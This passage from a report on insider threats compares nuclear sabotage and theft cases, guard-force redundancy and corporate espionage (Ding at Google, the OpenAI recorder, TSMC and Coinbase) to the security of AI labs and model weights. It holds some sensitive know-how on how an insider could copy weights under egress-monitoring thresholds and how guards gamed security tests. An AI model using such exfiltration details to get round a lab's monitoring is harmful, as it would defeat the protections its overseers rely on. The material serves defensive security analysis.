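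Published figures for the cost of the Doel 4 sabotage vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* gives an early estimate of €30 million, which covers only repairs. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) adds that the plant's owner, Electrabel, stood to lose €40 million a month while the reactor was off. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reported that Electrabel planned to restart it on 21 December, which would put the lost income at about €180 million. But ten years later, the Belgian broadcaster BRF put repairs and lost output together at just under €140 million. That is about $185 million at the exchange rate at the time of the sabotage, close to the $200 million that Bunn and Sagan gave in 2018. The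 monthly forecast was therefore probably too high, and €140 million looks like the best estimate.

Electrabel said no outsider had entered the plant, so suspicion fell on the people who worked there. Federal prosecutors took over the case and concentrated on terrorism, without ruling out a worker with a grudge. The investigation stalled because too many people could have reached the valve. The plant's access cards were poorly matched to people's jobs, and the area had too few cameras. The authorities closed the case in 2022 without identifying a culprit.

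There is little evidence that the sabotage at Doel was terrorism. Ilyass Boughalab, who passed a security check in 2009 and had access to a vital area of the plant, left to fight in Syria in late 2012, and a court later convicted him as a member of a terrorist group. But he left long before the sabotage. In the months after it, the plant reportedly dismissed about 60 workers over security concerns, and some of them had apparently become radicalised. But nobody claimed responsibility, and Bunn and Sagan knew of no case in which jihadists had actively recruited a nuclear insider.

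Sabotage is less certain at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, where workers found engine coolant in the oil of an emergency generator in October 2012. Both reactors were already shut down, but the generator would probably have failed if the plant had needed it. The operator investigated and found signs of tampering, although its spokeswoman said the evidence was "not conclusive", according to the Associated Press' *Possible generator tampering found at nuke plant* (2012). Utility Dive linked the suspicion to a disgruntled employee at a time of bitter pay talks and very low morale. An employee told HuffPost, in *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System*, that the FBI was taking over. Bunn and Sagan still called it only "apparent" sabotage in 2014, so the role, access and motive of any culprit can only be guessed.

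Such incidents may be less rare than the famous cases suggest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear sites, counted 32 "possibly deliberate" damaging acts at 24 reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, or four or five a year. Insiders were suspected in most of them, though some may have been accidents. The count does not include each person's job or motive. Some of the sites were under construction, as Koeberg was. A plant under construction, much like the AI campus at Abilene, has a large, changing workforce and unfinished defences.

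### How far the cases can be trusted

Camp and Williams looked for patterns in seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites, including Smirnov, Elektrokhimpribor, Koeberg and Doel 4. Five of the seven had a financial motive, but three of those five followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when whole workforces lost most of their income. Without those three, the count is two out of four, so the cases may not conflict with Herbig's finding that money has become less common as a motive for espionage. Both samples are too small to guide a security budget.

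The other findings depend less on one economic crisis. Two of the seven insiders were temporary contractors, and none of the sites had a strong culture of reporting odd behaviour. Most of the insiders used the access they had for their everyday work. Software that looks for unusual behaviour would have had trouble detecting Smirnov, because handling uranium was his job at Luch.

Like the Carnegie Mellon cases, these cases leave out any incident that nobody discovered or admitted. Camp and Williams noted in an earlier paper, *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, that nuclear operators have many forums for sharing safety incidents but no comparable one for security incidents.

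### A labourer with militant views

Sharif Mobley had extreme views and plenty of access to American nuclear plants, but nobody has found that he harmed them. He was a contract labourer who carried supplies and helped with maintenance at the plants from 2002 to 2008. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) lists 76 weeks of work at Salem and Hope Creek in New Jersey and between two and four weeks at each of three Pennsylvania sites and one in Maryland.

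Salem and Hope Creek are neighbours with separate licences, so the audit counts six plants where Bunn and Sagan count five. Mobley could walk around inside the plants without an escort, but he couldn't enter the vital areas that hold safety equipment.

Mobley told fellow union members that they were brothers, but that they should "look out" if a holy war came. He called people who were not Muslims infidels, and someone saw a website with a picture of a mushroom cloud on his computer. An employee who had known him since 2002 knew all this, but it came out only during an investigation after Yemen arrested Mobley in March 2010 as a suspected al-Qaeda member. He is also accused of shooting a guard there while trying to escape.

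The Electricity Forum's *Beef up nuclear employee screening* dates his alleged radicalisation to 2006 and notes that he still passed background checks in 2008. But his views may have hardened later. NRC managers, after talking to the plants' owners, saw no evidence that he had become radical before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. The checks also had gaps, because many previous employers would confirm only dates of employment for fear of being sued.

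The rules required Mobley's colleagues to report suspicious behaviour. But NRC inspectors told the auditors that the training was essentially about recognising drug and alcohol abuse, and the signs it taught included yawning, shaky hands and outbursts of temper. A worker with that training might not have thought to report a remark about holy war. Others may have taken it as a joke, or not wanted a fellow union member to lose his job. Bunn and Sagan add that people often keep quiet because reporting a concern makes trouble for themselves.

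Mobley spent 88 weeks at these sites and, as far as anyone knows, did his job. The usual reading is that the plants were lucky, which is fair, because he might have been dangerous and the system for noticing him failed. One case isn't enough to estimate how often extreme views lead to harm, but this one is a reminder that they need not. It also suggests what to ask colleagues to report. An AI company that asked to hear about every worker with doubts about AI would probably receive reports on many harmless people. A remark about what someone will do when a war comes is much rarer and more worth reporting.

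### Uranium compared with model weights

How far the nuclear cases apply to an AI project depends on what a thief would take. Stealing model weights differs from stealing uranium in important ways at almost every stage.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What remains after the theft | Less uranium than before | The original, unchanged |
| How much a thief needs | Kilograms, perhaps 18.5 kg for a bomb | One complete copy |
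| What a detector at the exit can sense | Radiation | Nothing that distinguishes one disk from another |
| Whether someone has to enter the site | Yes | No, a hacker can copy weights over a network |
| What the owner gets back by catching the thief | The uranium | A copy, with no guarantee that it is the only one |

Bunn and Sagan's main finding about nuclear theft does not carry over to the theft of AI model weights. Somebody has to carry uranium out of a building, which favours people who are allowed inside. A hacker in another country can steal weights remotely, so there is no reason to expect insiders to be behind every theft of weights. They may still be behind many of them, particularly at a site with good computer security.

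Checking inventory also fails to reveal the theft of model weights if the thief copies them and leaves the originals. In 1979, David Dale, a temporary contractor at a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina, stole two cans of low-enriched uranium and demanded $100,000 for their return in a letter. The manager checked the store, found the cans missing and called the FBI, which identified Dale from his handwriting within days and recovered the cans from a field three miles away. The plant reportedly lost $1 million because it closed for two days to search. A lab that received a similar letter about its weights could find every file in place, so it would have to search its computer records for signs of copying. Catching the thief would not show whether someone else already had the model.

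A lab can, however, measure the data leaving its site, which is its closest equivalent to weighing uranium. Smirnov's thefts show that a large allowance for discrepancies can hide theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data centre normally sends out 100 terabytes a day and investigates only when the total is more than 3% higher than expected. A two-terabyte model could leave in one day without triggering an investigation. Luch's allowance was just as generous, but a thief there had to steal week after week, which gave the institute many chances to catch him. A thief of weights might need only one day, so a lab has to set its allowance well below the size of a model.

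Detectors at the exit caught the insider in one of the seven cases that Camp and Williams compared. In 2009, a radiation monitor at the Los Alamos laboratory caught a technician, Alex Maestas, leaving with a piece of gold contaminated with plutonium. A data centre could search people for disks, but no sensor can identify which disk holds the model weights.

Abdul Qadeer Khan's case is closer to the theft of model weights, because he took information. Khan was an engineer at FDO, a Dutch subcontractor for URENCO, the European uranium enrichment consortium. India's nuclear test in 1974 led him to write to Pakistan's prime minister and offer his help. That October he spent sixteen days at URENCO's Almelo plant, translating secret documents about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. His clearance did not cover this work. Hobbs and Moran think FDO deliberately skipped the approval he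 needed because his skills were in such demand. He took notes in Urdu and told colleagues he was writing a personal letter.

One colleague reported Khan three times for keeping restricted documents at home, but no official investigation followed. Suspicion grew only after enquiries about specialised centrifuge parts led back to the Pakistani embassy. Khan's superiors moved him to a job without access to the secrets. This alerted him to their suspicion, and he left for Pakistan in December 1975. He took designs for almost every URENCO centrifuge then in development, though URENCO still had its own copies. His information helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and he later supplied centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence, but the case later failed on a technicality.

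URENCO's experience suggests that the owner of stolen information may not learn of the theft until someone starts using the information. An AI lab might similarly discover that its weights have been stolen when it notices a copy of its model running elsewhere. The case also shows that encouraging staff to report concerns achieves little if nobody acts on the reports.

The lessons about sabotage need less adjustment for data centres. The attack at Doel damaged a steam turbine, a machine that non-nuclear power plants also use, and an attack on a data centre's power or cooling could be expensive in much the same way. If half the staff can open a plant room and no camera covers it, investigators will have the same trouble identifying the saboteur as the Belgian prosecutors had. However, more people might be willing to sabotage a data centre, because they wouldn't have to worry about causing a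 meltdown. Wilkinson went out of his way to avoid releasing radiation, and Bunn and Sagan think many nuclear saboteurs wanted only to send a message to management.

### Few sites and many inspectors

Nuclear sites also have a regulator. In the United States, workers must pass background, criminal, psychological and drug checks before they can move around a reactor site alone. In 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission carried out 162 security inspections at power plants and the most sensitive fuel facilities and made 64 findings. No equivalent agency inspects American AI data centres, where owners, tenants and contractors largely decide vetting and security among themselves. Companies are also building AI sites much faster than anyone has built reactors, so each new site has to train its guards and technicians with little experience of its own.

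The nuclear rules that AI companies may want to copy are changing. In April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted to run its security inspections with about half the resources, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. Two months later, its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed less frequent random drug tests for most employees, among many other changes. It estimates that the changes together would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years while keeping security adequate. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, argues that the commission is dangerously undermining the protection of nuclear plants. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, but the commission confirms the cuts to inspections.

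One of the proposals would let companies escort the workers who build a reactor instead of putting them through a drug-testing and fitness programme. Escorts might also appeal to an AI company, which would not have to vet thousands of builders who will soon leave. But with one escort for every ten of the 6,400 daily construction workers at Abilene, the site would need about 640, roughly six times the permanent staff Crusoe first expected there.

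## Does adding guards make a site safer?

Managers who fear thieves often hire more guards, but this can make a site less secure, although it is hard to say how often this happens. Each new guard can help watch for thieves but is also another insider, usually with keys and sometimes with control of the alarms.

### How often the guard is the criminal

*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) examined 62 insider crimes for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know what an attack on its nuclear weapons programme might look like. Most of the crimes took place at ordinary targets such as banks, museums, post offices and armoured-car firms. Guards were responsible for 41% of the crimes at targets that had them. Bunn and Sagan describe this as 41% of insider thefts, which is close, but the sample also includes some smuggling, embezzlement and vandalism.

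In one case, a guard at an electronics warehouse invited a crime ring to take $2.7 million worth of computer chips during his shift. In another, an armoured-car guard stole $1.5 million while his two colleagues were getting coffee. He left a note in which he told them he had taken the money and asked them not to call the police.

The sample is small and far from random. Hoffman's team began with 97 incidents and dropped 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the case was unsolved, then another 13 because the organisations wouldn't cooperate. Most of the refusals came from banks and armoured-car companies. Armoured-car companies employ many guards, so the missing cases might have raised the 41% figure. The team gives no raw count for that figure, but guards took part in 15 of the 62 crimes, which suggests that about 37 happened at guarded targets. An earlier RAND study found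 36%, but the two studies share some cases.

A bigger problem is that nobody recorded what share of the staff were guards. If guards made up 10% of the workforce, a guard was about six times as likely as a colleague to commit one of the crimes. If they made up 41%, guards and colleagues were equally likely to commit one. If they made up 70%, as they might at an armoured-car firm, a guard was less than a third as likely as a colleague. Guards also spend more time alone with valuables than most employees, so even a high rate wouldn't prove that they are less honest. The 41% figure is good evidence that guards are sometimes the thieves, but it is little help in deciding whether a lab should trust its guards less than its technicians.

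Hoffman and colleagues thought the security routines at many guarded targets were adequate but people didn't follow them. They suggested rotating guards out of monotonous jobs or paying them more, and considered poor motivation an even more serious problem at nuclear sites that used contract guards. One museum more than tripled its guard force after an insider theft. But it also stopped using guards from outside companies, trained its own thoroughly and rewarded long service, so any improvement may have had little to do with the number of guards.

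### The guards who killed Indira Gandhi

In June 1984, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest shrine. She and her family then received death threats, and extra guards went on duty at her residence. According to Bunn and Sagan, the officer in charge of her personal security said afterwards that his team had aimed to stop an attack from outside and had not expected one from inside the house.

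Other officials had seen the danger and suggested posting Sikh bodyguards only on the outer perimeter of the compound. Gandhi refused because she thought it would damage her political reputation. She asked how she could "claim to be secular" after removing members of one community from her house. On 31 October, two of her Sikh guards shot her dead. Beant Singh had protected her for years and was her favourite. Satwant Singh had only recently joined the guard, and may have been brought in as part of the effort to protect her with more people.

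Following the officials' advice would probably have saved Gandhi's life, at least that day, but it would have been unjust to move every Sikh bodyguard because of their religion, including those who would have died to protect her. It might also have created new enemies, because a transfer from the prime minister's side to the outer fence would have felt to many guards like a demotion, the kind of setback that preceded most of the sabotage in the Carnegie Mellon study. Gandhi's political reason for rejecting the advice had some merit, since separatists could have pointed to the transfers as proof that the Indian state would never trust Sikhs.

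On the other hand, there were specific reasons to suspect the guards, beyond vague suspicion of a minority. Her government had attacked the guards' holiest site a few months earlier, and some people were threatening to kill her for it. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule their security staff solely for personal or political reasons. This seems right but incomplete, because security staff can be prejudiced, and a leader who always deferred to them would sometimes exclude a whole group for no good reason.

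A fairer policy would have restricted everyone, for example by letting no guard of any faith carry a gun near her without a supervisor from another unit. This would have cost more and been inconvenient, and two conspirators might still have defeated it. Letting guards ask for a different post without losing pay or rank would have helped those with divided loyalties, but a guard planning a murder would not have asked. An AI lab could face a similar choice if its government fell out with a country where many of the lab's technicians were born.

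A background check would not have solved the problem either. Beant Singh was loyal until a few weeks before the killing, according to Bunn and Sagan's later guide. Long service did not guarantee loyalty in Afghanistan, where Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful regional official and the president's brother, was killed in 2011 by his principal guard, who had worked with the family for seven years.

### How more guards can mean less security

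After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less safe.

The case for more guards comes from the engineering idea of redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* illustrates it with a car that has separate braking circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, two will fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. But this calculation holds only if the circuits fail independently, and Sagan argues that guards often don't.

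A new guard may be an insider who defeats all the other guards. Sagan compares this to adding engines to an airliner. An extra engine can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Boeing weighed these risks when it designed the 777 and decided two engines would be safer than three or more.

Guards may also shirk because, unlike braking circuits, they know about each other. A guard who hears a noise and knows that nine others are on duty may assume that one of them will check it.

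Managers may also become overconfident and take risks that cancel out the extra protection. Sagan cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. Engineers had worried that the cold would affect a seal in one of the rockets, and four senior managers at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle exploded. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's gradual acceptance of known faults. An AI company might make the same mistake by storing more copies of its model weights at a site because the site has so many guards.

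The danger from insiders grows as a site adds guards. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each guard has a 50% chance of spotting an intruder and a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal.

| Guards | Chance that all of them miss an intruder | Chance that at least one is a willing thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |
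| 100 | Practically zero | 9.5% |

The first ten guards cut the chance of missing an intruder to about 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of them is a thief is only about 1%. Adding another 90 barely reduces the chance of missing an intruder any further, but it raises the chance of having a thief to 9.5%. If exactly one intruder comes and every guard willing to steal succeeds, the site is safest with nine or ten guards, when its total risk of theft is about 1.1%. If the chance that an intruder comes is only one in ten, the best number falls to six.

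These results assume that guards notice or miss an intruder independently. If they all rely on the same camera and it breaks, ten guards may be little better than one. The example also assumes that one guard's honesty has nothing to do with another's. In one of Hoffman and colleagues' cases, a guard captain at an armoured-car firm used his position to get his son hired under a false name, and the two robbed one of the firm's vehicles. If thieves tend to come in groups like this, the chance of having at least one is lower than in the table, but the chance of having several, who could defeat a two-person rule, is higher.

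The result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% rate. Among the Americans with classified access whom Taylor and Snow studied, one in 100,000 was a traitor. If guards were that reliable, a group of 100 would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a thief, and there would be little reason for Sagan's worry about insiders. Contract guards are probably less reliable than that, but nobody knows by how much. Extra guards also don't stop remote hackers, so they help an AI lab less than they help a uranium store.

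### How strong are these effects?

To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards it falls to zero. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that other assumptions are at least as plausible and lead to very different results. The table applies four of them and combines the guards' individual chances in the same simple way.

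| Guards | Each addition takes 15 points off everyone | Each addition cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts it by 5% | A lone guard is nearly useless, but guards improve in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A manager should stop at two guards under Sagan's assumption, but should add many more under Bunn's last one. Bunn points out that many sites around the world employ large guard forces, which suggests that people with experience don't see effectiveness collapse after a handful of guards. But he admits there are no public data on how strong these effects are.

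Bunn also gives reasons why a larger guard force might do better. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. One traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

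The speed of hiring may matter more than the final number of guards. Bunn warns that managers in a hurry may weaken background checks, shorten training or make the existing guards work longer hours. They may also hold down pay to cover the cost. He found some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that all of this happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001. AI companies, which are opening sites even faster, are exposed to the same problem.

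Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation. Infiltration by insiders was enough to make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the damage worse. Overconfidence didn't cause a backfire by itself, but left the site more vulnerable to an insider. An earlier version of the paper explains how the backfire happens. Security improves at first, but eventually there are more guards than the managers can supervise, and infiltration becomes easier. Security then falls, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards.

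The simulation uses no data from real guard forces, and it assumes that the capacity for supervision stays the same as the guard force grows. The finding that adding guards can backfire depends heavily on that assumption, so a company that also added supervisors might avoid the problem.

### What happened at Y-12

Bunn wanted to settle the question with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. Such tests have exposed weaknesses, but the guards know when a test is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk during it.

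In January 2004, the Department of Energy's Inspector General found that Wackenhut, a security contractor, had been cheating on exercises at Y-12, the nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. According to Bunn and Sagan, managers told the guards about the plans for mock attacks, and the guards then worked out their defence and placed obstacles where they would help. The contractor also put its best people on duty and enlarged the shifts, and guards tampered with the equipment that monitored the exercises.

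Those results measured how well a larger, hand-picked force could stop an attack it knew about in advance, so they were a poor guide to how many guards Y-12 needed. The cheating didn't require any guard to wish the site harm. A contractor wants to look good to its client, and a guard wants to please the contractor. These motives differ from leadership's values much less than treason does. An AI company that rewards its security contractor for passing tests creates the same temptation, especially if the contractor's managers know when the tests will happen.

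Eight years later, the three protesters who reached the uranium store exposed a different weakness at Y-12. They set off several alarms on the way, but nobody responded for some time. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as before, and the cameras guards could have used to check each alarm had been broken for months.

Guards stop responding under those conditions because checking every alarm takes too long and is almost always a waste of time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a guard needs ten minutes to check each alarm on foot. Checking 20 false alarms a day takes a little over three hours, but checking 200 takes 33 hours, which is more than one guard can do in a day. More guards could have shared the walking, but working cameras would have let one person dismiss most of the alarms without walking to them. The break-in also shows why independence matters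 so much in the earlier example. All the guards relied on the same alarms and cameras, so they were all likely to miss the same intruder.

### Who guards the guardians?

If guards need watching, so do the people who watch them. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom a husband sets over his wife. The economist Hurwicz (2007) took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The question seems to lead to an infinite regress, because every guard needs another guard, and a society has only a finite number of people. Hurwicz thought there were several ways to avoid this regress.

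One way to end a chain of guards is with someone who is honest and has enough power or respect to keep others in line. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" and gives certain judges as an example, though he admits that they may be rare. Somebody also has to recognise them, and that judgment can be wrong. Indira Gandhi was certain she could trust Beant Singh, one of the two bodyguards who killed her in 1984.

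The chain can also form a circle. One guard watches the treasure, another watches that guard, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third, so three people are enough to leave nobody unwatched. But Hurwicz says that this works only if watching someone actually makes them honest, and that it fails if the three agree to share the treasure. More than one insider took part in 20 of the 62 crimes that Hoffman and colleagues studied. In one of them, seven guards who collected coins from a city's parking meters stole more than $3 million over two years, and their on-site supervisors took part.

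Hurwicz's other answer relies on self-interest. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed part of it to their own. Higher officials eventually set up a sting that led to arrests. They didn't need to be unusually honest to do this, because the sting helped their careers and protected them from blame. The first Y-12 case is similar, since Wackenhut had an interest in good results, while an inspector general's job is to find failures. An AI company could copy this by paying a separate firm to test its guards without warning and ensuring that the firm loses nothing when the guards fail.

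In a democracy, voters can be at the top of the chain of oversight, because they can remove officials who tolerate corruption. The public has no such power over a private AI company. There, the contractor oversees the guards, the lab or its landlord oversees the contractor, and leadership is at the top, answering to its board and shareholders and, where the law applies, to the government.

Hurwicz didn't think the right arrangement of watchers could enforce every rule. His example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which the authorities never enforced effectively. Whether a rule can work depends partly on what the people under it want. If most of a lab's guards opposed its work, extra supervisors might help very little, particularly if the lab hired them from the same places as the guards.

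## What do corporate espionage cases show?

Uranium thieves and dishonest guards mostly took objects they had to carry out of a building. An AI project's most valuable property is information, so *corporate espionage*, in which someone takes a company's secrets for a rival or a foreign state, should be a closer guide to its risks. Of the six recent cases of espionage and related crimes considered here, two happened at AI companies and two at firms that make AI hardware. In the other two, criminals offered money to staff at a cryptocurrency exchange and a car maker. Those staff were probably closer in pay and status to an AI project's guards and technicians.

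### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found a hidden audio recorder in a San Francisco room where executives met, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or join its meetings. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors accused him of intercepting conversations. OpenAI dismissed him, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

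Nobody has established Alfozan's motive. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). They also say that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country after his arrest (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). A Saudi consulate offered to cover his whole bail, which the judge compared to a "blank check". All this would fit either a spy or an engineer whose government wanted him home and helped him when he got into trouble abroad.

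The same judge, Alex Tse, first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk but released him in November on a $1 million bond. Tse found "no spy story" in the case as it then stood, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation might not be over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his case returns to court in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

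The alleged crime required someone who could enter the building and reach the room unnoticed, but very little of the access an engineer has. Many guards and cleaners can reach such a room unnoticed more easily than an engineer who has no work there.

### Linwei Ding's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that lets thousands of chips in a data centre act as one supercomputer, so he had permission to read confidential documents about the chips and the systems around them. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that Google called him a junior employee.

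Ding started copying files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department's *Indictment* (2024) describes guards across Google's campus, cameras at most entrances, badge readers and software that logged file transfers, but Google did not notice the copying for about 19 months.

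Google came close to discovering Ding's main uploads in December 2023. Its security staff had noticed a later, much smaller batch, and on 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding was in China at the time, looking for investors. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case, according to The Wire China.

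Google's entry records for that day showed Ding at work in California. Another employee had scanned Ding's badge there on 4, 6 and 8 December, and later told Google that Ding had asked for this to be done while he travelled, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague may have thought it was a harmless favour. A badge reader can't identify the person holding the badge, but a guard who knew the staff might have noticed. The entrance camera recorded the scans, but nobody looked at the footage until Google had another reason to suspect Ding.

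Three weeks after the interview, Google received a tip that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. The tip gave Google a reason to search its old records, where it found the uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Ding seems to have wanted a better career. According to The Wire China, a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success, before a start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. He made the first uploads in the same month as his video call with Rongshu's chairman. He later founded his own company and told investors that fewer than ten people in the world could build what he could. His lawyers said the files were personal notes. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage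 Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that one of them told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the alleged secrets. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone, but the theft charges didn't require them to.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which under US law means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to hand it any secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

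In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to repay about $189,000. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports that he was also fined $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

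Ding's sentence was far below the maximum, since each theft count carried up to ten years. Anyone considering a similar theft might now expect a smaller penalty than they would from reading the Justice Department's announcements. However, Ding also lost his job and his reputation.

### Leaks and smuggling at the hardware makers

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, discovered a leak in 2025 during routine monitoring of its staff. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with taking secrets about TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. Two had worked at TSMC until it discovered the leak. The third had moved from TSMC to the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC chipmaking machines.

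Prosecutors accused the third engineer of asking his former colleagues for confidential information so that his new employer, Tokyo Electron, could improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC. They asked for prison terms of up to 14 years and later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese arm. Tokyo Electron dismissed the engineer.

The supplier mostly shared TSMC's aims, since both wanted machines that made good chips, but it also wanted to beat its competitors to the contract. An AI lab's suppliers have a similar reason to find out what the lab plans to buy, and many of them employ the lab's former staff. A request from an old colleague is harder to refuse or report than one from a stranger, and may not feel like espionage.

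In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three people of breaking export laws by sending servers to China from Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. The servers allegedly went through the company's buildings in Taiwan. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) describes all three as employees, but also reports that Super Micro put two employees on leave and fired a contractor. One of the two employees was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president. The group allegedly hid the real customers behind another company and used false paperwork and dummy servers to pass inspections.

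The group allegedly bought servers worth $2.5 billion in total from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors say the aim was to increase sales. The charges were still pending in August, when The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted that Taiwan had also detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation.

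The three are accused of defying the US government, not of stealing from Super Micro, which was paid for the servers. If the charges are true, checking whether junior staff shared leadership's aims would not have helped, because at least one of the three belonged to the company's leadership. A government that relies on a supplier to keep chips from a rival has the same principal–agent problem as a lab that relies on a guard.

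### One bribe that worked and one that didn't

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed customer-support agents outside the United States to copy its customers' details. The agents, many of whom worked for an outside contractor, needed access to these records to do their jobs. The criminals obtained names, addresses, images of identity documents and other information on about 69,000 people, and used it to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money.

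The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest. It estimated that the affair would cost it $180 million to $400 million. Customers allege in a lawsuit that one agent in India took $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. Indian police arrested a former agent in December 2025.

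A much larger bribe failed at Tesla. In summer 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visitor, befriended a worker at the company's Nevada factory and offered money, eventually $1 million, for help putting malware on its network. His group planned to steal data and demand a ransom. The worker reported the offer to Tesla, which told the FBI. The worker then kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents gathered evidence. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021, and a court sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

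The size of the offer doesn't explain the difference. An agent who sold a thousand photographs at $200 each would have made $200,000, a fifth of what the Tesla worker turned down.

However, the acts were very different. Copying a customer's record was a small step beyond normal work for agents who looked at such records all day, and the victims were strangers. The Tesla worker would have had to take part in a single, obvious attack on an employer and its staff. Most people would find such an attack more repugnant and expect a heavier penalty for it.

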